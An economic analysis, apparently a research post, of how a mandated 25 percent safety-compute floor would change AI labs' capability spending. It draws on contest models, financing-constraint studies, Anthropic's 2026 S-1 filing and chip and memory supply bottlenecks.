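If the floor covers just one lab in the race for a fixed prize, that lab doesn't absorb it either. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) gives the equilibrium of a contest whose participants value the prize differently. A lab with higher costs behaves like one that values the prize less, so the formula carries over. If lab i pays c_i for a unit of capability compute and D is the sum of all n labs' unit costs, lab i buys

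K_i = ((n − 1)V / D) × (1 − (n − 1)c_i / D)

as long as this is positive. With the 25 percent floor, the units of capability compute are:

| Labs in the race | Each lab, if the floor covers all | The covered lab, if it covers one | Each rival, if it covers one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75 | 74.1 | 92.8 |
| 3 | 75 | 59.7 | 100.2 |
| 4 | 75 | 41.0 | 104.2 |

When the floor covers only one lab in a race of three, that lab cuts capability compute by 37 percent, and its research budget shrinks to about 80 units. Its chance of winning drops from 33 to 23 percent. It cuts more than it would under a common rule because its rivals don't also cut, so each unit it buys adds less to its chance of winning. In a race of six, the covered lab would drop out. This extreme result follows from the assumption that labs gain nothing from compute except a chance at the prize. With three labs, total capability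 compute falls by 8 percent if the floor covers one and by 20 percent if it covers all three.

A safety floor on a single lab might therefore make it spend much more or much less than before. The lab would let itself fall slightly behind if that only slightly reduced what it could expect to win, but would spend more to keep up if it stood to lose nearly everything. Real labs probably face some of both. A lab's own estimate of how far behind it could safely fall would be more informative about ε than its total spending.

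Overall progress also depends on how rivals respond. A common worry, which Fudenberg and Koh mention, is that a rival will press ahead if one lab slows down. In the table this happens with three or four labs, though not with two. In models where all labs share the risk of a catastrophe, rivals may slow down instead. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect that if one company credibly commits to going slower, its competitors will slow down too. In Gan's model, if one lab all but stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent of compute, but risk falls by only 27 percent as much as it would under a common rule. For a small amount of restraint, such as a 20 percent cut, whether rivals press ahead or slow down depends on how large the prize is compared with what each lab keeps whoever wins. Gan's baseline lies exactly at the point where rivals don't respond.

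### What a higher cost does to safety

Whether more expensive compute makes labs safer depends, as Jensen and colleagues found, on how fast safety gets harder as performance improves. They define the two as follows:

performance = B × K^b

safety = A × S^α / performance^θ

Here S is safety compute, A and B are constants, and safety is the odds that the lab avoids causing a disaster. The exponent b determines how much performance gains from more compute, α determines how much safety gains, and θ determines how much harder safety becomes as performance improves.

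For two identical labs, a higher price improves safety if and only if θ > α/b, because doubling both kinds of compute multiplies safety by 2^(α − θb). In the main illustration, performance and safety both grow with the square root of compute, so a higher price improves safety only if θ is above 1. The condition was checked numerically at many parameter values, without a general solution to the model.

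A floor is much better for safety than a plain price rise. In the square-root case with θ = 0.5, a price rise that cut both kinds of compute by 20 percent would lower the odds of avoiding a disaster by about 5 percent. The floor with a fixed budget would more than double those odds, because safety compute would more than quadruple.

The same condition determines whether people who care mainly about safety should want labs to absorb the floor. Full absorption gives the lab 25.3 percent more of both kinds of compute than a fixed budget does. The lab is safer with the larger budget if θ is below α/b, because the extra safety compute then outweighs the extra capability, and safer with the fixed budget if θ is above α/b. This comparison leaves out any benefit from more time before powerful AI arrives, which would favour the fixed budget.

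### What the demand for tokens shows

The closest published estimate to ε is for customers rather than labs. Demirer and colleagues studied open-source models on OpenRouter, where several hosting companies often offer the same model at different prices, so the price differences don't reflect model quality. They compared each host's daily token sales with its price, allowing for its speed, its response delay and how much text it could accept at once.

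The estimated elasticity was 0.55 without controlling for which model a host was selling. Comparing hosts of the same model raised it to 1.08. The preferred estimate, which also controls for lasting differences between hosts and daily changes in each model's popularity, is 1.11. Its standard error is 0.22, so elasticities from about 0.7 to 1.5 are compatible with the data.

An elasticity near 1 for tokens is only weak evidence that the fixed-budget result holds for research compute. When a host raises its price, customers can buy the same model from another host, but a floor raises the cost of a lab's capability compute wherever it buys its chips. Demirer and colleagues expect demand for tokens as a whole to respond much less than demand for a single host's tokens. Some of the measured response may also come from OpenRouter's software rather than from customers, since the software chooses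 the host for many requests, partly by price.

Other differences could push the estimate the opposite way. The data capture reactions within days, whereas a floor would last for years, and a lab can change far more in that time. Demirer and colleagues also warn that they couldn't fully rule out that demand affected prices as well as the reverse. Customers buy tokens for immediate use, while a lab buys research compute for what a future model might earn or for its position against rivals. The estimate is more useful for predicting how customers would react if a lab charged them more.

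### When labs value the safety work

The extra safety compute might benefit the lab by, for instance, making its products more reliable or making it easier to get new models through the checks before release. The earlier example assumed that the extra compute was worth half its price to the lab. More generally, let v be the average value to the lab of each dollar spent on it. The floor then raises the net cost of capability compute by (1 − v) × 25.3 percent, and the research budget grows if the lab cuts capability compute by less than 20 percent.

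| Offset v | Capability compute, ε = 1 | Research budget, ε = 1 | Capability compute, ε = 2 | Research budget, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 100 | 59.8 | 79.8 |
| 0.25 | 79.0 | 105.3 | 66.4 | 88.5 |
| 0.5 | 83.4 | 111.2 | 74.1 | 98.7 |
| 0.75 | 88.4 | 117.9 | 83.1 | 110.8 |
| 1 | 94 | 125.3 | 94 | 125.3 |

With ε = 1, any offset (v > 0) makes the total budget grow. With ε = 2, the budget grows only if v is above about 0.53. Labs could therefore meet much of a safety floor by raising their budgets, even if they are quite sensitive to cost, provided they find the safety work useful.

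The offset works less well when the labs' purchases raise the price of chips. It reduces the part of the burden that acts like an ordinary tax, but the extra safety compute occupies just as many chips however much the lab values it. To a close approximation, the burden becomes

φ = (1 − v) × εη / (ε + η) + ε / (ε + η)

When ε and η both equal 1, the burden falls from 1 to 0.75 at v = 0.5, and it is still 0.5 when the lab values the safety compute at its full cost.

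There is no good estimate of v. The AI Futures Project assumes that a fifth of safety compute in effect advances capabilities, which would put v at around 0.2 before counting any other benefit. Labs probably have different values of v. Redwood Research argues that if extra capability brings diminishing returns, a developer in a stronger position will spend more on safety. The leading lab may then value the required safety work more than a lab trying to catch up does, and so cut less capability compute to meet the same floor.

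The offset also depends on who chooses the work. A lab that can pick its own safety projects will pick those it finds most useful. Redwood Research warns that a developer under pressure from regulators or the public will instead do work that satisfies them, which may be worth little to the developer and do little for safety. Regulators who try to prevent this face a trade-off, because the safety work that labs value most is often work that also improves their products. If a strict definition excluded that work and v fell from 0.5 to zero, a lab with ε = 1 would keep 75 units of capability compute instead of 83, and its safety compute would fall from 28 units to 25.

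## Whether labs can raise the extra money

To keep most of its capability compute under a safety floor, a lab has to raise the money to expand its research budget, by up to 25 percent in the example with 100 units.

Judging by its finances, which became public in October 2026, Anthropic could probably have paid for a 25 percent floor that year without much trouble. Whether it could keep paying over the longer run is much less certain, because it has promised to buy several times as much compute as its cash would cover.

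### How economists recognise a firm that is short of capital

In a perfect capital market, a firm can always fund a good investment, because outside money costs no more than the firm's own. *Financing Constraints and Corporate Investment* (Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen, 1988) argues that outside money usually costs more. Selling shares involves fees, which in the early 1970s ranged from 4 percent of the proceeds for large issues to 14 percent for small ones. US tax law also favoured funding investment from retained profits over issuing new shares. The paper's main reason, however, is that managers know more about a firm's prospects than investors do. Investors who can't tell good firms from bad ones offer all of them an average price, so a good firm may give up a project rather than sell its shares too cheaply.

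If outside money is expensive, a firm should invest more when it earns more cash, even if its opportunities haven't changed. Fazzari and colleagues tested this on US manufacturing firms from 1970 to 1984. They expected the firms that paid the lowest dividends to be the most financially constrained, since those firms invested nearly everything they earned. At these 49 firms, each extra dollar of cash flow was associated with about 46 cents of extra investment, significantly more than at firms that paid high dividends.

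In *Do Investment-Cash Flow Sensitivities Provide Useful Measures of Financing Constraints?* (1997), Kaplan and Zingales read the same 49 firms' annual reports and looked at each firm's cash, unused credit lines, debt restrictions and managers' statements about funding. In 85 percent of firm-years, they found no evidence that the firm was unable to invest more. Hewlett-Packard, one of the supposedly constrained firms, told its shareholders in 1982 that funding itself had never limited its growth. Investment also followed cash flow more closely at the firms that looked less constrained, the opposite of what the original test assumed.

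Their model shows how this can happen. A firm invests I, of which W comes from its own funds and the rest from outside. The investment returns F(I), and raising an amount E of outside money costs an extra C(E). If the firm maximises its profit, an extra dollar of its own funds raises investment by

dI/dW = C″ / (C″ − F″)

Here C″ is how quickly the extra cost of outside money climbs as the firm raises more, and F″, which is negative, is how quickly the returns to investment fall as it invests more. The formula doesn't include the size of the extra cost. Suppose outside money costs 10 percent more than the firm's own, however much the firm raises. C″ is zero, and investment doesn't respond to cash flow, although the firm invests less than it would if it had enough money of its own.

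The cash-flow test would be hard to run on AI labs anyway, because there are few of them and most have short financial histories. Reading their filings, as Kaplan and Zingales did for other firms, is more practical.

### Labs between constrained and abundant

Kaplan and Zingales treat constraint as a matter of degree: a firm is more constrained the larger the gap between the cost of its own funds and the cost of outside funds. The burden formula can take this into account. Suppose that whenever a lab spends 1 percent more on compute, its funding becomes expensive enough to raise the effective price of compute by ω percent. If chip prices don't change, this has the same effect on the lab as a chip supply with an elasticity of 1/ω, and the capability burden is

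φ = ε(1 + ω) / (1 + εω)

For a lab with ε = 0.5, the burden is 0.50 if ω is 0, 0.67 if ω is 1 and 0.86 if ω is 5. As ω grows, the burden approaches 1, the fixed-budget result.

A moderate rise in the cost of capital makes little difference to the burden. Suppose a lab pays for compute two years before earning anything from it, and investors raise their required return from 10 to 12 percent a year when the lab spends 10 percent more. The effective price of compute then rises by 3.7 percent, ω is about 0.38, and the burden is 0.58 instead of 0.50. The lab would come close to the fixed-budget result only if investors refused to provide more money or demanded a much higher return.

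### What forced pension payments did to investment

A floor forces a lab to spend money regardless of how good its other investments are. US pension law similarly requires a company that has promised its workers a fixed pension to pay into its pension fund when the fund holds less than the company owes them. Rauh (2004), in *Pensions, corporate finance, and public policy*, used these payments to test whether losing cash reduces investment, and published the study in the *Journal of Finance* in 2006.

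Franzoni's *Underinvestment vs. overinvestment* gives the formula for the size of the payment. From 1995, a company whose fund held 60 percent or less of the pensions the company owed had to pay in at least 30 percent of the gap each year. At 80 percent funding, the minimum was 22 percent of the gap. A company that owed $100 million in pensions would therefore pay at least $12 million at 60 percent funding, at least $4.4 million at 80 percent, and nothing if the fund was full.

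A company in decline may neglect both its pension fund and its factories, so a simple comparison of companies with large and small payments would be misleading. But a company's prospects are unlikely to change suddenly at the funding levels where the formula does. Rauh could therefore control for how well funded each pension was and attribute the remaining differences in investment to the payments. His data covered 1,522 firms from 1990 to 1998.

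*Does Earnings Management Relieve the Negative Effects of Mandatory Pension Contributions?* (Phan, Khieu and Golec, 2017) reports an earlier finding that capital spending fell by $0.60 to $0.70 for each dollar of required pension payments. The fall was clearest among firms that looked financially constrained on measures such as credit ratings. Some evidence also suggested that competitors without such pension plans took up part of the lost investment, as rivals might if a safety floor covered only one lab.

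Other studies find a similar difference between constrained and unconstrained firms. In *Financing Constraints and the Cost of Capital*, Campbell, Dhaliwal and Schwartz (2012) found that required pension payments raised the cost of capital only at firms that already had more trouble raising money. Franzoni estimated that each dollar of payments reduced the market value of constrained firms by about $1.30. Without financing problems the loss should be zero, since paying a dollar into the pension fund also reduces what the company owes it. In *Investment and Capital Constraints*, Faulkender and Petersen studied the reverse case, a temporary tax break that let US companies bring home foreign profits cheaply. Constrained firms put most of this money into domestic investment, while unconstrained firms brought home more in total but didn't invest more.

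Rauh's estimate may not hold for ordinary firms. Bakke and Whited (2012), in *Threshold Events and Identification*, traced it to a small group of firms with badly underfunded pensions, which differed sharply from the rest. Among firms close to the funding thresholds, they found that required payments affected R&D and hiring but not capital investment. Because capability research is R&D, this criticism weakens Rauh's estimate for capital investment more than the lesson for AI labs.

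Rauh's estimate gives a rough capability burden. Suppose chip prices stay constant and a lab cuts capability compute by 0.65 units for each extra unit of safety compute it has to buy. Under a 25 percent floor, it ends up with 80.5 units of capability compute and 26.8 of safety compute. Its research budget grows to 107.3 units, and the burden is 0.69. Cuts of 0.60 and 0.70 units would give burdens of 0.64 and 0.74.

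This figure is only a loose guide to what a shortage of cash might do. A safety floor raises the cost of every extra unit of capability compute, which gives even a lab with plenty of cash a reason to cut back. A pension payment doesn't have that effect, because it doesn't grow when the company builds another factory. The figure is also an average over firms with very different access to money.

Investors might also be reluctant to pay for a floor. Phan and colleagues suggest that lenders hesitate to fund a company with large required pension payments because they fear their money will go into the pension fund instead of profitable projects. Investors could hesitate for the same reason if they saw safety compute as money lost. They also often take a share sale as a sign that managers think the shares are overpriced, but they would have less reason to think this of any one lab if every lab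 sold shares at once to comply with a new law.

### Anthropic's cash and commitments

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed an S-1, the prospectus a company must publish before it first sells shares to the public in the United States. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as showing that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Cash flow for the first half of the year was positive, at $3.9 billion. The accounts also show a loss of about $80 billion, but it didn't use any cash. He attributes it to notes that convert into shares, which were revalued after the shares became more valuable.

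Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, about fourteen times as much as a year earlier, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. In the third quarter alone, revenue was $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11 percent.

Accounts of how much compute Anthropic has promised to buy differ by more than $200 billion.

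| What the total covers | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cloud contracts (Kahn) | at least $475bn |
| Contracts starting in 2026–27, plus capacity starting in 2028–31 (Forlini) | $542–567bn |
| Cloud contracts plus chip leases (Kahn) | up to $750bn |
| All compute commitments (Mowshowitz) | roughly $800bn |

The middle figures are consistent if they cover different contracts. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, adds $417 billion of contracts that start in 2026 or 2027 to between $125 billion and $150 billion for capacity that starts later. She separately reports $125.2 billion in rent for Anthropic Direct, a plan under which partners build and run data centres and Anthropic leases the computing equipment. Kahn's $475 billion plus this rent and the $150 billion for later capacity comes to $750 billion, his higher total. So the $567 billion probably excludes the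 rent and about $58 billion of other cloud contracts. Mowshowitz's $800 billion may be rounded up, or may include interest, which the rent figure excludes. The calculations below use $750 billion.

Some of the money may come from the companies that sell Anthropic its compute. Forlini lists potential financing of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, found more detail in Amazon's quarterly report: $8 billion of convertible notes, an option to invest up to $5 billion more, and a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers compute. Suppliers may be easier to convince than other investors because they can see how much compute Anthropic uses. Anthropic lists that visibility as a risk, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft also compete with it and could learn from what they see.

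Anthropic's share sale should raise more money, but the amount is unknown. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) leaves the price and number of shares blank, and existing shareholders will keep the proceeds from the shares they sell.

### What a 25 percent floor would cost Anthropic

Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026. If the floor applied to this spending and the company kept all its capability compute, it would need to spend 25.3 percent more, as in the example. The last two rows of the table apply the same percentage to all its commitments. They assume that research gets either 55 percent of the compute, as in Gan's baseline, or 80 percent, about research's share of Anthropic's compute spending in those six months.

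| Period | Research compute | Extra cost of full absorption | Money to compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2026 | $9.7bn | $2.5bn | $3.9bn cash flow |
| One year at the same rate | $19.4bn | $4.9bn | $131bn cash |
| All commitments, 55% for research | $413bn | $104bn | $131bn cash |
| All commitments, 80% for research | $600bn | $152bn | $131bn cash |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic could have paid for full absorption out of its cash flow and had $1.4 billion left. But the cost of $1.2 billion a quarter equals about two thirds of its adjusted operating profit for the third quarter, and research spending was probably higher by then.

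Anthropic in 2026 looks financially unconstrained by the standards of Kaplan and Zingales. Its cash would cover more than six years of research compute at its first-half rate of spending. A company whose compute is limited by money doesn't usually leave $131 billion unspent. A shortage of chips would better explain the unspent cash and would fit Anthropic's statement that demand has historically exceeded its capacity.

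But a company can have a lot of cash because it has even larger bills coming. Anthropic's cash covers about 17 percent of its $750 billion in commitments. If suppliers provided all $77 billion of the potential financing, Anthropic would still need more than $540 billion from customers or investors. The contracts run from one to 20 years, so Anthropic doesn't need all the money at once, but it owes much of it whether or not it uses the compute.

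As of June 2026, Anthropic's customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than 2 percent of what the company has promised its suppliers. Kahn reports that about 80 percent of its revenue comes from businesses that pay for what they use, and that many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. The company is trying to move large customers to multiyear contracts with minimum payments by offering lower prices.

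In 2026, Anthropic therefore had abundant capital for a floor on the compute it was already using. It will have abundant capital for a floor on the compute it plans to use later only if its revenue keeps growing fast or investors remain willing to fund it. If it has already earmarked all its cash for existing contracts, it would have to raise all of the $104–152 billion. A floor that took effect several years from now, like the one ptd proposes, would apply to this larger and less secure budget.

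Even then, absorbing the floor in full would raise Anthropic's total compute bill by only 14 to 20 percent. If the company can finance $750 billion of compute, it can probably finance much of the increase too.

### Other developers

OpenAI seems to depend more on investors than Anthropic does. Before the S-1, PitchBook (2026) estimated that OpenAI had $0.16 of annual recurring revenue for each dollar of capital, compared with $0.37 at Anthropic. PitchBook described the capital as already deployed, but the S-1 showed that Anthropic had spent hardly any of its capital, so the ratio is a better guide to how much each company has raised than to how much it has left. If OpenAI's revenue covers less of its compute bill than Anthropic's does, its ability to pay for a safety floor depends more on its next funding round.

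Google and Meta have large advertising profits to draw on, so they don't depend on AI sales for funds. Google can even help finance Anthropic, a competitor. Both could probably find the extra money for a 25 percent safety floor on their research compute. But they also have many other businesses to invest in, so they may choose not to spend it this way.

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, is harder to classify. Between May and October 2026 it agreed to supply Anthropic with up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029. SpaceX apparently values the rent from these chips more than the research it could do with them. That would make it capital-abundant as defined here, since it isn't buying all the compute it could use. But it may also be renting out chips because it needs cash for its rockets and satellites. In either case, once its contracts allow, it could meet a floor partly by keeping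 chips it would otherwise rent out, which would mean losing rent instead of having to raise new money.

Small developers are the most likely to have trouble raising the extra money. Fazzari and colleagues found that small manufacturing firms kept almost 80 percent of their profits to pay for growth, while the largest kept about half. A young AI company without profits has to persuade investors to pay for everything.

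### If AI valuations fell

The higher a lab's valuation, the less of the company it has to sell to raise a given amount. Anthropic (2026) announced in May that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, so the new investors got less than 7 percent of the company. At that valuation, raising another $152 billion to meet a safety floor without cutting capability research would mean selling about 14 percent. If the valuation fell by 70 percent, it would mean selling 34 percent. Existing shareholders might accept the smaller loss of ownership to keep capability research going but refuse the larger one.

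There was little sign of such a fall in late October 2026. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 45 percent higher than in the second quarter, a rise that Mowshowitz calls disappointing by the company's standards. The company's value implied by prediction markets fell by only about 4 percent on the news, although investors already knew the quarter had been difficult.

In a serious downturn, several sources of money could shrink at once. Customers would spend less, share sales would raise less, and the suppliers that had promised financing would be losing business themselves. Anthropic would still owe its suppliers for compute it had ordered before the downturn. A lab that had planned to cover half of the floor with new money would then be back to the fixed-budget result.

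The 2008 financial crisis gives some idea of what labs would cut. Campello, Graham and Harvey, in *The Real Effects of Financial Constraints*, surveyed 1,050 chief financial officers and found that financially constrained firms planned deeper cuts to technology, employment and capital spending than other firms. Mezzanotti and Simcoe (2024), in *Research and/or Development?*, found that US companies that had to refinance during the crisis made large cuts to R&D, mostly to basic and applied research and much less to product development.

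Safety research could be among the first things a lab in this position cuts, since much of it doesn't lead to a product soon. Without a floor, the lab might cut safety from 6 to 3 percent of its research compute. With a fixed budget of 100 units, a 25 percent floor would then leave capability research with 75 units instead of 97, a loss of 23 percent, compared with 20 percent if safety's share had stayed at 6 percent.

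Losing customers could, however, make the floor cheap to meet for as long as Anthropic could keep paying its suppliers. If the company still has to pay for the chips those customers were using, it can use those chips for safety research without spending more.

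## Whether extra money buys extra chips

A lab that can pay for a safety floor still has to find compute to buy, and there is little to spare in late 2026. Anthropic says it has too little compute to meet its customers' demand. If suppliers can't make more chips, extra money mostly raises the price of existing ones.

In the first few months of a floor, the large labs as a group would get hardly any extra chips. Over two to four years, they could get many. A single lab could get extra chips much sooner by outbidding other buyers.

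### From an order to working compute

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips for Nvidia and AMD, had short supply of its two most advanced processes, 3nm and 2nm, in September 2026 (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*). TSMC is expanding quickly, and *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese account of its October earnings call, mentions nearly 25 building projects. One is a newly announced 3nm plant in Taiwan, which should start volume production in the first half of 2028, roughly 15 to 20 months after the announcement. Its chips will then still need packaging and installation.

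Packaging joins each processor to its memory. TSMC's method, CoWoS, places the two side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Packaging was the first major bottleneck for AI chips, from late 2024 to early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*. The bottleneck has since eased. *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* (techsoda, 2026) cites a forecast that the shortfall would shrink from about 20 percent early in 2026 to about 10 percent by the end of the year. TSMC plans to double its CoWoS output from about 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 260,000 by 2028, according to *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026). New packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026).

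Memory production is harder to expand. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor. *Which AI Bottleneck Matters Most Right Now?* (upcurious) reports that memory makers have run out of factory space for new machines and that one new plant won't produce wafers until the second half of 2028. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a December 2026 estimate by the market research firm IDC that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of the available capacity for DRAM and NAND, the two main types of memory chip. According to the article, IDC expects no relief before the second half of 2028, and some in the industry expect the shortage to last until 2029 or 2030.

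The chips also need a building with electricity. capefearadvisors found a July 2026 filing in which the data-centre company TeraWulf leases out about 401 megawatts at a site in Kentucky, for delivery across 2027 and 2028, between 6 and 30 months after the filing. By upcurious's figures, a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 170,000 memory wafers and 55,000 wafers of 3nm processors. Filling the Kentucky site with these chips would take about 68,000 memory wafers and 22,000 processor wafers.

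### Which step is the bottleneck

Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, considers power the binding constraint in Anthropic's filing because some power contracts run for 20 years and will outlast several generations of chips. Such long contracts are a serious financial risk for Anthropic, but they aren't evidence that the company has chips waiting for electricity.

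TSMC told investors in October that its demand estimates already account for data-centre construction, power supply and its customers' finances, and that demand still exceeds what it can make. *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* (박, 2026), a Korean account of the call, adds that TSMC had sent a team to the United States to check on power and building sites. TSMC had a reason to sound confident, since chip shares had just fallen on fears of a slowdown, but it is also spending $60–64 billion in 2026 based on that judgement.

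In late 2026, chips seem scarcer than buildings or power, and memory seems to be the scarcest part of the chip. *Global Smartphone Shipments Fall 6.7% in Q2 2026* (Popal, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) reports that memory costs rose nearly 300 percent in a year. The bottleneck has moved from packaging to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), according to techsoda.

Advanced wafers are nearly as scarce. TSMC expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, although its chairman said he couldn't tell whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow, according to 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*. The chip designer Broadcom also needs more wafers, optical parts and circuit boards, according to EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026).

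A chip needs wafers, memory and packaging, so whichever is hardest to expand limits how much more compute labs can get by paying more. More packaging equipment would get labs few extra chips while memory is short, and if memory supply grew, wafers would soon become the limit.

### What a higher bid buys today

Labs order most of their compute long before they use it. Global Data Center Hub puts Anthropic's lead time at 12 to 18 months. By November 2026 Anthropic's obligations, mostly for compute, had reached $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). If a floor took effect in December 2026, labs would mostly have to meet it with compute they ordered in 2025.

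Even a signed contract doesn't guarantee that compute arrives on time. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the cloud companies only as they deliver capacity, and that it can cancel any block Microsoft hasn't delivered. Microsoft said in October that some of the chips it rents from other companies were running late.

Some of the money companies now spend on data centres buys no extra chips. Microsoft's plan to invest $190 billion in its 2026 financial year includes about $25 billion for higher component prices, according to an Epoch AI analysis reposted by traeai. Microsoft is paying about 15 percent more than the same equipment would otherwise have cost.

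TSMC doesn't simply sell to the highest bidder either. Chen's sources say Nvidia and Apple still dominate its advanced capacity, although Amazon's cloud business has recently gained a larger share of 3nm production. TSMC's gross margin fell to 66.4 percent in the third quarter. The cost of starting up new plants and processes explains at least part of the fall, but the margin would probably have risen if TSMC were charging as much as buyers would pay. If suppliers ration chips, prices rise less than the burden formula implies, but the labs as a group still get no extra chips if suppliers can't make more.

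The fastest way for a lab to get more compute is to rent existing chips. SpaceX agreed in May 2026 to supply Anthropic with compute for $1.25 billion a month, with the first capacity arriving in May and June, according to the SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026). The deal gave Anthropic more compute within weeks but did not add to the world's supply of chips.

### One lab or all of them

From here on, η measures only new supply. It is the percentage by which the total amount of AI compute rises when its price rises by one percent. Labs covered by the floor can also get compute that other buyers give up. Let θ be the covered labs' share of all compute purchases, and ε_u the percentage by which other buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by one percent.

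Suppose buyers take 100 units in total and the price rises by one percent. Suppliers provide η more units, and the other buyers, who hold 100 × (1 − θ) units, give up (1 − θ) × ε_u of them. All of this goes to the covered labs, which started with 100 × θ units. In percentage terms their compute therefore grows by

**η_c = (η + (1 − θ)ε_u) / θ**

This is the supply elasticity that the covered labs face, so η_c takes the place of η in the burden formula.

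A reasonable value of θ for a floor on all the large labs is 0.3. Epoch AI estimates that the best-funded frontier developers together use less than half of the world's AI compute, so their share could be 40 percent. If about three quarters of that goes to research, as Anthropic's accounts suggest it does at that lab, research at these labs uses 30 percent of the world's AI compute. This estimate treats the compute that serves the labs' own customers as belonging to other buyers.

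Nobody has measured ε_u. Phone sales give a hint of how buyers react when chips get expensive. IDC expects the average phone price to rise by 28.7 percent in 2026 and shipments to fall by 14 percent, which implies an elasticity of about 0.6. The true figure for phones is probably higher, because the average price also rises when cheap phones disappear from the market. But companies that earn money from AI compute may be less willing to cut back than phone buyers are. The example below uses 0.5.

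Suppose, then, that θ = 0.3, ε_u = 0.5 and suppliers can't provide any more compute, so η = 0. The covered labs face a supply elasticity of 0.7 × 0.5 / 0.3, or 1.17. If their own demand elasticity ε is 0.5, the capability burden is

φ = 0.5 × (1 + 1.17) / (0.5 + 1.17) = 0.65

In the example with 100 units, the labs' research budgets grow to about 108 units and capability compute falls from 94 units to about 81. Under a fixed budget it would fall to 75. Larger budgets can therefore prevent about a third of the loss in capability compute, even if the floor doesn't increase chip production, as long as other buyers give up some chips.

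If the labs' share of purchases, θ, were 0.5, the burden would rise to 0.75. A larger share is plausible because labs growing faster than other buyers account for more of the new chips than of the existing ones. If the floor covered every buyer, θ would be 1 and no one else would be left to give up chips, so the burden would be 1.

A floor on one lab is much easier to absorb. Research at a lab with a tenth of the world's AI compute might account for 8 percent of purchases. With ε_u = 0.5 and no new supply, the lab faces a supply elasticity of 5.75, so its burden is 0.54, close to the 0.50 it would have if chip prices stayed constant. However, the lab's own ε may differ from the group's because its rivals don't have to cut back when it does.

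The difference between a floor on one lab and a floor on all labs may be even larger than these figures suggest, because several of Anthropic's suppliers also develop AI. According to Forlini, Anthropic warns in its S-1 that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs". These companies might rent Anthropic more chips if it alone were under a floor, but if they were under the same floor, they would need more safety compute themselves just when Anthropic asked for more. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, would be in the same position.

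### How the burden changes over time

There is no published estimate of η for AI compute. Over a few months it must be close to zero, since the chips that will arrive by then are already in production. Labs could still get a little more compute from existing chips, for example by keeping old ones in use longer.

Memory data allow a rough estimate of how far extra money will buy extra chips over the next year or so. Memory costs nearly quadrupled in the year to July 2026. In the third quarter, phone shipments were 22 percent lower than a year before, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). If each phone still contained as much memory as before, phone makers used about 0.18 percent less memory for every one percent rise in its cost. If other non-AI buyers reacted the same way, and AI takes about half of all memory, the memory available for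 AI grew by a similar percentage.

This points to an η of about 0.2 after 12 to 18 months. Phone makers may also have put less memory into each phone, which would make the true figure higher. New output from memory makers would also raise it, as would higher compute prices that let AI buyers increase their bids for memory by a larger percentage. The shortage of advanced wafers could lower it, because labs can't use extra memory without processors.

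Over two to four years, suppliers can build new plants. The packaging shortage of late 2024, for example, had largely eased two years later. But the expansion suppliers are already planning doesn't count towards η, which measures only what they would add in response to a higher price. With chip-making equipment also in short supply, they may not be able to add much before 2028. The table below uses an η of 1 for this period, which is a guess. It also assumes ε_u rises over time, as other buyers reach the end of their contracts and find ways to use less compute.

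| Time after labs learn of the floor | η | ε_u | Burden if all large labs are covered | Their capability compute | Rise in price of compute | Burden if one lab is covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | 0 | 0.1 | 0.84 | 77.7 | 17% | 0.65 |
| 12–18 months | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.63 | 81.5 | 6% | 0.54 |
| 2–4 years | 1 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 83.0 | 2% | 0.51 |

All rows assume that labs have an ε of 0.5 and can raise the money. Capability compute is relative to the 94 units the lab would have had without the floor.

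The burden depends only modestly on the guess for two to four years. With an η of 0.5 instead of 1, the burden on all large labs would be 0.58, and with an η of 2 it would be 0.53, close to the minimum of 0.50 for this ε. In this range, the labs' own demand matters much more. If ε is 1, as in a race for a fixed prize, the burden is 1 in every row.

The burden on all large labs is most uncertain in the first few months. It would be 1 instead of 0.84 if no other buyer gave up any compute, and 0.65 if other buyers were as flexible as in the worked example.

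Labs can start ordering chips as soon as they know a floor is coming. The last row therefore roughly describes their position on the day a floor takes effect if they had two years' notice, and the first row describes it if they had none.

### Who pays for the extra compute

In the worked example with θ = 0.3 and no new supply, the price of compute rises by about 7 percent. For every $100 that all buyers spent on compute before the floor, they now spend about $107.30. The covered labs pay $4.80 of the increase. Other buyers pay the remaining $2.50 and get about 3.5 percent less compute than before.

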